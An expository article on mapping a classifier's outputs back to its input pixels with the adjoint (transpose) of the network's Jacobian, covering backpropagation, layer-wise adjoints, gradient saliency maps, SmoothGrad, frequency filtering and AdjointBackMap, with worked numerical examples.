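# Mapping a neural network's output back to its input with the adjoint of its Jacobian

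## The adjoint of a network's Jacobian

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a list of scores, one for each class. The adjoint of the network's Jacobian is a linear operator that maps in the opposite direction, from a list of numbers as long as the output to an array with the shape of the input, which a program can display as an image. For a single class, that array holds the derivative of the class's score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

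The operator is used mostly in training. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working out how to adjust a network's weights, uses it to carry the error measured at the output backward one layer at a time, collecting a derivative for every weight on the way. The last step of the pass yields an array over the input pixels. Training rarely needs this array, according to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), but people use it to study why a network gave an image a certain score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) displayed it as a map of the pixels that matter most to a class.

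Of the many related methods, some apply the adjoint exactly. Others, such as guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, replace the true derivative at certain layers with a different rule. Both kinds produce a backward map, an image-shaped array obtained by propagating from a score, a hidden unit or a convolution kernel back to the input.

### Layers, scores and the Jacobian

A feedforward network is a chain of functions, its layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before:

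f(x) = f_K(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and may add constants, called biases. An activation function then acts on each sum separately. Without activation functions, the chain would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A very common activation function in image networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

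A small example can be computed by hand. The network's input is an image with two pixels, x = (2, 1). Its three hidden units have no biases and take weighted sums of the pixels with weights (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The sums are 1, 3 and −1, which ReLU turns into the hidden values (1, 3, 0). A matrix A with rows (4, −1, 2) and (1, 2, −1) then maps the hidden values to scores for two classes. The first class scores 4·1 − 1·3 + 2·0 = 1 and the second scores 1·1 + 2·3 − 1·0 = 7, so the network puts the image in the second class.

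The numbers 1 and 7 are scores, which here means outputs before softmax, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. A hidden unit also has a score, which is its weighted sum before the activation function. The third hidden unit has a score of −1, but its value after ReLU is 0.

The Jacobian J of a network is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, taken at one input. It has one row per output and one column per input value. In the small network, near x = (2, 1), the third hidden unit stays at zero and the other two pass their sums on unchanged. The first score is therefore 4(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − 5x₂, and the second is (x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂. The rows of J are the gradients of these scores, (3, −5) and (3, 1).

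Each column of the Jacobian holds the effect of one pixel on all the scores, and each row holds the sensitivity of one score to all the pixels. *The Neural Echo* (2026), which describes networks in the language of signal processing, associates saliency maps with rows because they use the derivatives of one output. It associates work on adversarial attacks (small changes to an image that alter its classification) with columns because that work studies how changing an input pixel affects the output.

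Multiplying J by a small change v in the pixels gives the resulting change in the scores, to first order: f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + Jv. How small v must be for this to be accurate depends on the network. For v = (1, 2), Jv = (3 − 10, 3 + 2) = (−7, 5), which predicts scores of −6 and 12 at the new input (3, 3). This prediction is exact because J stays the same as long as the same hidden units are on. Here, that is the region where x₁ is larger than the absolute value of x₂, and (3, 3) lies on its edge. With v = (1, 3), the prediction for the first score is −11, but at (3, 4) the first hidden unit has switched off, the third has switched on, and the true score is −5.

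### The adjoint identity and the dot product

J carries a change in the pixels forward to a change in the scores. To explain a score one wants to travel the other way, and linear algebra supplies an operator for this whenever both spaces have an inner product. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the ordinary dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The adjoint of J is the one linear operator J* that satisfies

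⟨u, Jv⟩ = ⟨J*u, v⟩

for every v with the shape of the input and every u with the shape of the output. With the ordinary dot product J* is simply the transpose Jᵀ, the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, since uᵀJv and (Jᵀu)ᵀv are the same number.

We can check this on the small network with v = (1, 2), as before, and u = (1, 1). On the left, Jv = (−7, 5), and its dot product with u is −2. On the right, Jᵀu is the sum of the two rows of J, (6, −4), and its dot product with v is 6 − 8 = −2.

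The vector u selects the quantity to study. Setting u = (1, 0) gives the first score, (0, 1) the second, and (1, 1) their sum. Setting u = (−1, 1) gives the margin by which the second class leads the first, and Jᵀu is then (0, 6). Near this input, the first pixel therefore has no effect on the margin, although it raises both scores. The two sides of the identity are two ways to compute the same number. One can propagate a change v forward through the network and weight the resulting changes in the scores by u, or map u back to the input and take its dot product with v. The second way is more efficient when there are many possible changes v, because a single Jᵀu serves all of them.

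Although Jᵀu can be called an image, it represents a linear functional, or covector, which is a linear rule that takes a vector and returns a number. "Take the first score" is a covector on the output space because it turns a list of scores into one number. Composing it with J gives a covector on the input space, which takes a change v in the pixels and returns the first-order change in the score, here 3v₁ − 5v₂. *You Only Linearize Once* (Radul, Paszke and colleagues, 2022) describes the backward operation in the same way: given a linear function of small changes in the output, find the corresponding linear function of small changes in the input. The documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, calls this operation a pullback, a term from geometry.

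The covector takes an image-shaped array and returns a number, so it is a different kind of object from an image. The dot product lets us represent it as an image-shaped vector. By Riesz's representation theorem, every continuous linear functional on a complete inner product space equals the inner product with exactly one vector in that space. For the functional 3v₁ − 5v₂, that vector is (3, −5). The vector has one entry per pixel, so a program can colour each pixel according to its entry.

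Some papers separate pulling back a covector from converting the result to a vector. *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* (2024) defines the adjoint between the dual spaces, the spaces of covectors, so it needs no inner product. Covectors are row vectors, and pulling one back means multiplying it on the right by J. The dot product is needed only to turn the resulting row into a column and treat it as a point in image space.

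That last step requires choosing an inner product, and the resulting picture depends on the choice. Suppose someone records the first pixel in units half as large, so that all its values double. The ordinary dot product on the new scale corresponds to 4a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ on the old one. Under that inner product, the vector (3/4, −5) represents the same functional, because 4 · (3/4) · v₁ − 5v₂ = 3v₁ − 5v₂. The first pixel now looks a quarter as important, although the network is the same and its score responds in the same way to any given change in the pixels. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) makes the corresponding point about training, that a gradient belongs to the dual of the space of weights, and an optimiser needs a duality map, which depends on the choice of norm, to turn it into a change of the weights. Backward maps almost always use the plain dot product, which weights every pixel and colour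 channel equally. This convention is reasonable, but the resulting map still depends on how the input is scaled.

### Computing the adjoint one layer at a time

The chain rule gives the Jacobian of the whole network as a product of the layers' Jacobians, each taken at the values that the current input produces:

J = J_K … J₂ J₁

Transposing a product reverses its order, so Jᵀ = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Kᵀ. To compute Jᵀu a program therefore starts with u at the output and applies the transposes one after another, last layer first:

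r_K = u, r_{k−1} = J_kᵀ r_k for k = K, …, 1, and Jᵀu = r₀

Every intermediate result is a vector the size of one layer. Programmers call Jᵀu a vector-Jacobian product, or VJP, and call the procedure that computes it reverse-mode automatic differentiation.

The program never needs J itself, which can be very large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a classifier with 1,000 classes has a Jacobian of about 150 million entries. The Jacobians of single layers can be far larger. A first convolutional layer with 64 kernels of 3 by 3 pixels has 1,728 weights, but if its outputs keep the width and height of the image, its Jacobian has nearly half a trillion entries, almost all of them zero. The program instead stores the 1,728 weights and a routine that applies the Jacobian's transpose.

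*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* counts one pass forward and one back, so a VJP takes about twice as much computation as evaluating the network. JAX's documentation puts the network's value and a VJP together at about three times the arithmetic of the value alone. The higher figure probably includes the work of computing each layer's derivative as well as applying it. For polynomials, the Baur–Strassen theorem of 1983 gives a bound. If a circuit of additions and multiplications computes the polynomial, a circuit at most five times as large computes its whole gradient. None of these multiples depends on the number of pixels. A program could also build the gradient from forward passes, but each of those yields only one column of J, so a 224-by-224 colour image would need 150,528 of them.

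Radul and colleagues split reverse-mode differentiation into three program transformations: forward differentiation, a step that separates the linear part of the result from the rest, and transposition of the linear part. Transposition preserves the amount of work exactly, in the way they count work, so running a derivative backward takes no more work than running it forward. The constant-factor increase in work comes from the differentiation step. JAX's gradient function composes these same three steps.

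The backward pass needs memory that grows with the number of layers. The layer Jacobians depend on the values inside the network, so the program has to keep those values from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them. It can reuse the stored values, so backward maps for ten different classes need one forward pass and ten backward ones.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) formalises neural networks in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks. It proves that backpropagation computes the adjoint of the derivative of any well-formed network built from the operations it supports, provided the derivative rule for each operation is correct.

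### The adjoint of each kind of layer

The Jacobian of a fully connected layer y = Wx + b is W, so the backward step multiplies by Wᵀ. The bias b affects neither, because it does not depend on the input.

A convolutional layer is linear too, but its matrix has a repeating structure. It slides a small array of weights, the kernel, along the input and takes a weighted sum at every position. With the kernel (1, 2) and three inputs there are two outputs, x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ + 2x₃. As a matrix the layer has the rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The transpose takes two numbers back to three:

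(u₁, u₂) → (u₁, 2u₁ + u₂, 2u₂)

Padding u with a zero at each end, to get (0, u₁, u₂, 0), and sliding the flipped kernel (2, 1) along it gives the same result, (u₁, 2u₁ + u₂, 2u₂). So the adjoint of a convolution is also a convolution, with the kernel reversed. Simonyan and colleagues state the rule in this form. With u = (1, 0) the result is (1, 2, 0), and with u = (0, 1) it is (0, 1, 2). Each active output adds a copy of the kernel, scaled by its value, at the inputs it came from, and overlapping copies sum.

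The same idea applies in two dimensions and with many channels, and software libraries call the operation a transposed convolution. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) writes out the adjoint for a four-dimensional array of weights. The adjoint maps an array with as many channels as the layer's output to one with as many channels as the layer's input.

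ReLU needs a different treatment because it is not linear. Near any nonzero input, however, it acts linearly, multiplying positive numbers by 1 and negative numbers by 0. This factor is the unit's gate. The backward step multiplies by the same gate, so a unit passes the backward signal unchanged if it was on during the forward pass and blocks it if it was off. The sign of the backward signal does not matter. DeconvNet, an early visualisation method, differs from the derivative on this point. ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, where software usually sets the gate to 0.

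Max-pooling shrinks an array by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If a window holds (1, 3, 0), the output is 3, and a small change in the first or third value doesn't change it. The backward step therefore sends the whole incoming value to the position of the maximum and zero to the others, so an incoming 5 becomes (0, 5, 0). Where windows overlap, one position can be the maximum of several, and the values sent to it are added. Average pooling is linear, and its adjoint divides the incoming value equally among the positions in the window.

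Most modern image networks also contain batch normalisation and residual connections. Batch normalisation rescales each channel. In a trained network whose stored statistics stay fixed, the Jacobian of this step is diagonal, so the backward step multiplies each channel by its scale factor. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving y = x + g(x), so x reaches the output along two paths. The adjoint adds the signals that return along these paths, sending u to u + J_gᵀu.

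The gates in ReLU and max-pooling are constant under small changes to the input, so the true derivative is the same as the derivative found by freezing every gate at its current setting and treating the network as linear. This fails for newer components such as the SiLU and GELU activations, layer normalisation and attention, whose gates vary smoothly with the input. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2026) points out that the gradient then has additional terms.

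These rules give the gradients of the small network without any algebra on the scores. The table shows the forward pass from the bottom row up and the two backward passes from the top row down.

| Place in the network | Forward value | Backward from score 1 | Backward from score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | (1, 7) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Hidden units after ReLU | (1, 3, 0) | (4, −1, 2) | (1, 2, −1) |
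| Hidden units before ReLU | (1, 3, −1) | (4, −1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Pixels | (2, 1) | (3, −5) | (3, 1) |

In the third column, from top to bottom, the transpose of A first maps the choice of score 1 to (4, −1, 2), the weights of the hidden units in that score. The gates (1, 1, 0) then set the last entry to zero. Finally, the transposed hidden weights map the result to 4·(1, −1) − 1·(1, 1) = (3, −5).

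The backward map can also start from a hidden unit. The third hidden unit's score, its sum before ReLU, has the backward map (−1, 1), which is the unit's weights. Its value after ReLU has the map (0, 0) because the unit is off. We take a hidden unit's score before its activation function so that the map can be nonzero even when the unit is off.

### Why the adjoint is not an inverse

It is tempting to think that carrying an output "back to the input" recovers the input, or at least the part of it that the network used. The small network shows that it doesn't. Its output was (1, 7), and

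Jᵀ(1, 7) = 1·(3, −5) + 7·(3, 1) = (24, 2)

whereas the input was (2, 1). The discrepancy isn't a matter of lost information. This particular J has an inverse, and because the network has no biases, Jx equals the scores exactly (the reconstruction identity), so J⁻¹(1, 7) does return (2, 1).

The vector (24, 2) is the gradient of half the sum of the squared scores with respect to the pixels. It gives the direction in which changing the pixels increases the combined magnitude of the scores fastest. This is useful for studying the network, but it is not a reconstruction of the image.

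The singular value decomposition shows exactly how the adjoint differs from the inverse. It factors any matrix into a rotation (or reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation. The inverse and the adjoint both undo the rotations, but the inverse divides by the stretching factors, while the adjoint multiplies by them again. For the small network these factors are about 5.9 and 3.1, so pushing x forward and pulling it back multiplies its components along the two axes by about 35 and 9. The adjoint equals the inverse only if every factor is 1. If a matrix has no inverse, the adjoint can be compared with the pseudoinverse, the nearest substitute, and the two are equal only if every factor is 1 or 0.

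A gradient has different units from an estimate of the input. Its entries are in score per unit of pixel value. If we multiply all pixel values by ten and divide the first layer's weights by ten to compensate, the gradient becomes ten times smaller, while any estimate of the input has to become ten times larger.

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, builds a method on this distinction. According to Shu, backpropagation follows the right connections through the network in reverse but carries a covector, not an estimate of the values that an earlier layer held. Shu relates the covector to such an estimate through the choice of inner product. If the input space has the inner product aᵀMb and the output space has cᵀNd, the adjoint becomes M⁻¹JᵀN. When the data and noise follow a linear-Gaussian model and M and N are the inverse covariances of the earlier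 and later values, this adjoint is the Wiener filter, the linear estimator with the smallest mean squared error.

The small network gives a simple example. Let M be the identity and N = (JJᵀ)⁻¹, which corresponds to uncorrelated pixels of equal variance and no noise. N maps the output (1, 7) to (−1/18, 13/18), and Jᵀ maps that to (2, 1). An adjoint can therefore serve as an inverse if someone first supplies information about how the data vary, which J does not contain.

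For a real network, that information has to come from examples. In the main experiments, Shu ran 4,096 training images through each vision model and, at selected points in the network, fitted a linear map from the VJP to the actual values there, then a second map to predict part of the remaining error. On 1,024 other images, reconstructions from four depths of the image classifier ResNet-50 had average cosine similarities to the original pixels of between 0.928 and 0.945, where 1 would mean identical up to scale. However, the original image determines all the gates and local Jacobians used in the backward pass, so the method never works from the hidden values alone, and Shu treats the similarity as a diagnostic, not a measure of correctness. Still, the need for two fitted corrections at every step suggests that a raw VJP is far from an estimate of earlier values. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals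 Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) likewise leaves the network and its transposed Jacobians unchanged, and inserts a trained rescaling after each transposed Jacobian to produce what it calls an inversion.

Another problem with a literal search for an input with the right output is that there are usually many such inputs. Shu also tried this on 16 images with the smaller network ResNet-18, adjusting an input over 2,000 optimisation steps to match its internal features to those of the original. The features reached a cosine similarity of 0.958, but the pixels had a similarity of only 0.035.

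## Gradient saliency: mapping a class score to pixels

The simplest backward map is the gradient of a single class score, which is Jᵀu when u has a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. Simonyan and colleagues turned this gradient into a picture for a 1,000-class classifier and called the result a saliency map.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) had earlier proposed, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explaining a two-class decision by the gradient of the predicted probability. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability. For classifiers with no useful derivative, they fitted a smooth classifier to imitate the original and differentiated that. In one test, a classifier separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species by the size of its petals and sepals. The gradients showed that *Iris setosa*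 differs from it by having smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by having larger ones. A single ranking of the features for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

### From the score to the map

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a score that is linear in the image, S(x) = wᵀx + b. Each weight is the change in the score per unit of change in its pixel, so the pixels whose weights are largest in magnitude matter most. A deep network's score is nonlinear, but its first-order Taylor approximation near a particular image is linear, with the gradient at that image as its weights. The gradient's largest entries in magnitude therefore mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, but the approximation doesn't imply that they will.

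The score here is the logit, the output before softmax. Softmax makes the probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so a class can gain probability merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason in a related experiment, in which they adjusted a blank image to maximise one class. The gradient of the probability P_c of class c shows the same dependence on the other classes:

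∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k)

In the small network from the previous section, the scores 1 and 7 give the second class a probability of 0.9975. The gradient of that probability is about (0, 0.015), while the gradient of the logit is (3, 1). The first pixel has no effect on the probability because it raises both scores equally, and the second has very little because the probability is already close to 1. Baehrens and colleagues noted that in the extreme case the probability is flat, so its gradient is zero. Logits avoid this problem, but their maps include pixels that raise every class's score equally and so do not affect the choice between classes.

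To make the picture, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry of the gradient. At each pixel they then kept the largest of the values for the three colour channels:

M(i, j) = max_c |w(i, j, c)|, where c is the colour channel

For the maps they published, they averaged the results over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

Taking the absolute value discards the sign of each derivative. The gradient of the small network's first score, (3, −5), becomes (3, 5), so the map no longer shows that brightening the second pixel lowers the score. Information about how the channels' effects combine is lost when only the maximum is kept. A pixel with derivatives (0.9, −0.9, 0) for red, green and blue gets the value 0.9, and so does a pixel with (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Yet brightening all three channels by the same small amount leaves the score unchanged for the first pixel and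 raises it by 2.7 times that amount for the second. The finished map therefore can't be used, as the gradient can, to predict how the score responds to a given small change in the pixels.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that dropping the sign of the derivatives, by taking absolute values, gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggested that the sign depends on context, since a ball gives negative derivatives if it is darker than its background and positive ones if it is brighter. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in the dataset they used. They also found that a few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, so the map can come out almost entirely black unless the colour scale has a cap, for example at the 99th percentile.

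### The localisation test

To test whether the maps could be used to locate objects, Simonyan and colleagues entered the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition (ILSVRC-2013), which required a class label and a box around the object. They had trained their network on 1.2 million images with class labels but no boxes.

For each of the network's five highest-scoring classes, they treated pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency as samples of the object and pixels below the 30% quantile as samples of the background. They used these samples to estimate the colours of the object and the background. GraphCut, an algorithm that divides an image into two regions by colour, then assigned every pixel to one or the other. Finally, they drew a box around the largest connected group of object pixels. They added the colour step because the saliency map may pick out only the most distinctive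 part of an object.

The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, the share of test images for which none of its five guesses had both the right label and a good enough box. The winning system, which used boxes in training, had an error of 29.9%. The team behind this method had an error of 50.0% the year before, with an entry that used older techniques and also trained on boxes. Some of the 46.4% comes from wrong labels, since the network's top-5 classification error was 17.7% on the validation images, and the rest comes from bad boxes.

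This is good evidence that large derivatives tend to fall on or near the object, but weaker evidence about how the classifier works. The boxes depend on the colour segmentation as well as the gradient, and the paper has no simple control, such as a box in the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put their subject. The test also compares the map with the object's position, but the classifier may use other parts of the picture. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score badly on the test.

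### Small changes and removed objects

A derivative gives the effect of a very small change in a pixel, but people looking at a saliency map often want to know what the score would be if the object were not there. In the small network, the first score has a derivative of 3 with respect to the first pixel. If the derivative stayed constant, lowering that pixel from 2 to 0 would take the score from 1 to −5. The actual score at (0, 1) is still 1, because the first hidden unit switches off and the third switches on as the pixel decreases.

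The opposite error occurs when a unit saturates, meaning that it no longer responds to further increases in its input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Similarly, when an image contains more than enough evidence for a class, the map can be blank at features that the score depends on.

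*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses this function to motivate an existing remedy, integrated gradients. The method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. On the path from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

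Comparing an image with a version that lacks an object requires choosing what to put in the object's place, a choice the derivative doesn't need. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zeros, the average of the data, another training example and a blurred image among the usual choices. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that a claim about what a model relies on must be tested this way, by masking regions and measuring the change in the output. Such tests take much more computation than a gradient. Their classification experiments divide each image into 64 regions, and ranking all 64 by a plain greedy search takes about 2,000 forward passes, while a saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass.

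### Why the maps look noisy

Raw saliency maps are usually grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both object and background. The derivatives are exact, so the score really does respond to those pixels at that particular image, and the grain is not a numerical error.

One cause is that gates switch between nearby inputs. At (2, 1.9), the first score of the small network is −3.5 and its gradient is (3, −5). At (2, 2.1), the score is −3.9 and the gradient is (−3, 1). The images and scores are nearly the same, but both derivatives have changed sign. Smilkov and colleagues observed similar behaviour in a real classifier. They gradually added a random perturbation, too small to see, to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The classification stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. *The Shattered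 Gradients Problem* (2017) found that the gradients of plain ReLU networks look more like white noise as layers are added, and that residual connections greatly reduce this effect.

Differentiation also exaggerates small, rapid variations. Suppose a score depends on one pixel as x + 0.01 sin(100x). The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the derivative is 1 + cos(100x), which swings between 0 and 2. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) makes the general point that taking a gradient multiplies each Fourier component of the function by its frequency. Frequency here means how fast the score varies as a pixel's value changes, not how fast the saliency map varies from one pixel to the next.

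Strided convolution and pooling add patterns of the latter kind. A convolution with stride 2 computes an output only at every other position, so its adjoint first inserts zeros between the incoming values and then applies the transposed convolution. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* notes that a periodic pattern remains if the kernel fills these gaps unevenly. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a simple example with stride 2 and a 2-by-2 kernel whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The adjoint places copies of this kernel side by side without overlap, so the gradient of the sum of the outputs is 1 at three pixels of every 2-by-2 block and −1 at the fourth, whatever the image shows. ResNets contain a more extreme case, a 1-by-1 convolution with stride 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks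 in Real-Time* (2023) notes that only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through that connection.

Max-pooling has a similar effect because it sends each incoming value back to a single position in its window. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the spatial frequencies of gradients at each layer of ResNet50 and found that high frequencies rose sharply at every max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, while a version with average pooling behaved quite differently. Some of the grain in a saliency map therefore comes from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned.

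Training does not necessarily make a network ignore useless pixels. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the upper-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random values. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps were nonzero in the corner. They concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful". However, the derivatives in the corner were correct, because the network did respond to those pixels even though they didn't help it classify the image. The map was misleading only as a guide to useful evidence, not as a measure of sensitivity.

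Training has even less control over how a network responds to patterns that never occur in the data. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues that these responses are left over from the network's random initial weights. Consistent with this, the Jacobians of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 became more aligned with the directions in which real activations vary. The paper studies hidden layers, but if the same is true of pixels, part of the noise in a saliency map is left over from initialisation. The form of training also matters. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks often have sharper and sparser gradients.

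Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested ReLU's role most directly in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in how closely a smooth activation function approximated ReLU, and measured the average spatial frequency of the resulting gradients. On all three datasets, the frequency rose as the activation came closer to ReLU. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 for ReLU and 0.202 for a smooth version, in the paper's scaled units. They interpret this as evidence that the noise reflects a network's reliance on high-frequency information. Training a smoother network can therefore produce cleaner gradients, but it doesn't improve the map of an existing ReLU network.

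### Averaging and filtering the gradient

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, deals with the fluctuations by averaging. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

g(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇S(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Smilkov et al. found that SmoothGrad worked well when the noise had a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and that averaging over more than 50 noisy samples made little visible difference. On 200 randomly chosen images, the maps looked more coherent to them than raw gradients or integrated gradients. They judged this by eye because they knew of no satisfactory quantitative test.

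The average has an exact meaning. Let S_σ(x) be the expected score of the image after adding the noise. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)]

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, under Gaussian noise, the expected gradient of the score at a noisy input equals the gradient of a blurred version of the score. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, therefore estimates the gradient of the blurred score. The equality holds only if the gradients keep their signs until after the averaging.

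SmoothGrad's averaging can hide a pixel that affects the score. In the small network, half of all small random perturbations of (2, 2) land where the gradient of the first score is (3, −5), and the other half land where it is (−3, 1). SmoothGrad averages the two gradients to (0, −2), so the first pixel disappears from the map, even though moving it in either direction raises the score by 3 per unit.

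The noise level also determines which features of the function appear. For the version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, Mehrpanah and colleagues extended their Fourier analysis and found that each frequency ω receives the weight

ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

The weight on each frequency is the product of a factor from differentiation, which suppresses low frequencies, and a factor from the noise, which suppresses high ones. This weight peaks at a frequency proportional to 1/σ, so doubling the noise halves the frequency the map emphasises. Maps made with different noise levels can provably contradict each other. Noise can also push pixel values outside their valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these samples as a source of further noise in the map.

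How far SmoothGrad departs from the original gradient depends on the network. In experiments that varied the activation function, Mehrpanah and colleagues used the change in average spatial frequency as a rough measure of this departure. On Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 for the ReLU network, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 for the network with a smooth activation function.

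Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, computes the gradient once and removes its high spatial frequencies with a low-pass filter. They chose the cut-off for each combination of network and method to maximise a faithfulness score. The score is high if adding pixels in the order the map ranks them raises the class probability quickly and removing them in that order lowers it quickly. On 1,280 other ImageNet images, filtering raised the score of plain saliency maps for ResNet50 from 0.18 to 0.28, and that of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. RISE, the best method that used only masking, reached 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for filtered saliency. Filtering made almost no difference on a second measure, which correlates the map with the effect of hiding random sets of pixels.

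Muzellec and colleagues consider the discarded frequencies uninformative, partly because filtered gradients predicted the network's output after a perturbation nearly as well as full ones. The adjoint identity shows when this holds. A filter with a sharp cut-off is a projection P that equals its own adjoint, so for a gradient g and a change v in the pixels,

⟨Pg, v⟩ = ⟨g, Pv⟩

If v contains only low frequencies, then Pv = v and the filtered map predicts the same change in the score as the full gradient. If v contains only high frequencies, the filtered map predicts no change, however strongly the network responds. Filtering is therefore reasonable for studying broad changes to an image, but it hides sensitivity to fine patterns. The cut-off is also the same for every image, as *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) points out, so the filter removes fine detail even when the class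 depends on it.

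## AdjointBackMap: mapping a convolution kernel to pixels

A backward map can also start from a kernel inside the network. The weights of a first-layer kernel already form a small image because the kernel acts on pixels, but the weights of later kernels, which act on the outputs of earlier layers, are hard to interpret on their own. *AdjointBackMap* (Wan and Choe, 2020) uses the adjoint to map such a kernel to an array with the shape of the input. The dot product of this array with the input exactly equals the kernel's output, which Wan and Choe regard as the crucial difference between their method and other explanations.

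The first version works only for networks without biases. *AdjointBackMapV2* (Wan, Cheung and Choe, 2021) extends it to networks with biases and batch normalisation.

### A kernel as a linear functional

At each position, a convolution kernel takes a weighted sum of a patch of the previous layer's output. If y is the patch and w the kernel, the result is c = ⟨y, w⟩. The kernel is therefore a covector on the space of patches, just as "take the first score" is a covector on the space of outputs.

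Let F be the part of the network that leads from the image x to this patch, and J_F its Jacobian at x. In a ReLU network without biases, F(x) = J_F x, for reasons given below. The adjoint identity then moves the Jacobian to the other side of the dot product:

c = ⟨F(x), w⟩ = ⟨J_F x, w⟩ = ⟨x, J_F* w⟩

The backward map is J_F* w. It has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel.

In a one-dimensional example, the network's input has four pixels, x = (1, 1, 3, 1). The first layer slides the kernel (2, −1) along them and produces the sums 1, −1 and 5, which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 5). The second layer's kernel is (3, −1). It gives 3 on the first patch, (1, 0), and −5 on the second, (0, 5).

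To map the second kernel at its first position, we multiply its weights by the gates of the patch, (1, 0), which gives (3, 0). The transpose of the first layer maps this to the pixels, giving 3·(2, −1, 0, 0) = (6, −3, 0, 0). The dot product with x is 6 − 3 = 3, as expected. At the second position, the gates are (0, 1), the map is (0, 0, −2, 1), and the dot product is −6 + 1 = −5.

If all the gates were open, the two maps would be (6, −5, 1, 0) and (0, 6, −5, 1), the same pattern shifted by one pixel. The closed gate makes their patterns differ. Wan and Choe observed this in trained networks, where a kernel's map changed as the kernel moved across the image, although its weights stayed the same.

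They also found that maps cover more of the image in deeper layers. A 3-by-3 kernel in the second layer can depend on 5 by 5 pixels, because each value in its patch comes from 3 by 3 pixels. However, few kernels used the whole area available to them, and some maps were entirely black. Closed gates can explain this too, because if every unit in the patch is off, the map is zero whatever the kernel's weights are. A black map therefore describes the kernel's response at one place in one image, and the same kernel may have a large map elsewhere.

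### The reconstruction identity

The step F(x) = J_F x follows from the way these networks respond to scaling. Multiplying the input of a linear layer by a positive number k multiplies its output by k, provided the layer has no bias. The same is true of ReLU, since ReLU(kc) = k·ReLU(c), and of average pooling and max-pooling. A chain of such layers therefore satisfies

f(kx) = k f(x) for every k > 0

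Differentiating both sides with respect to k gives J(kx) x = f(x). Setting k = 1 gives the reconstruction identity,

J(x) x = f(x)

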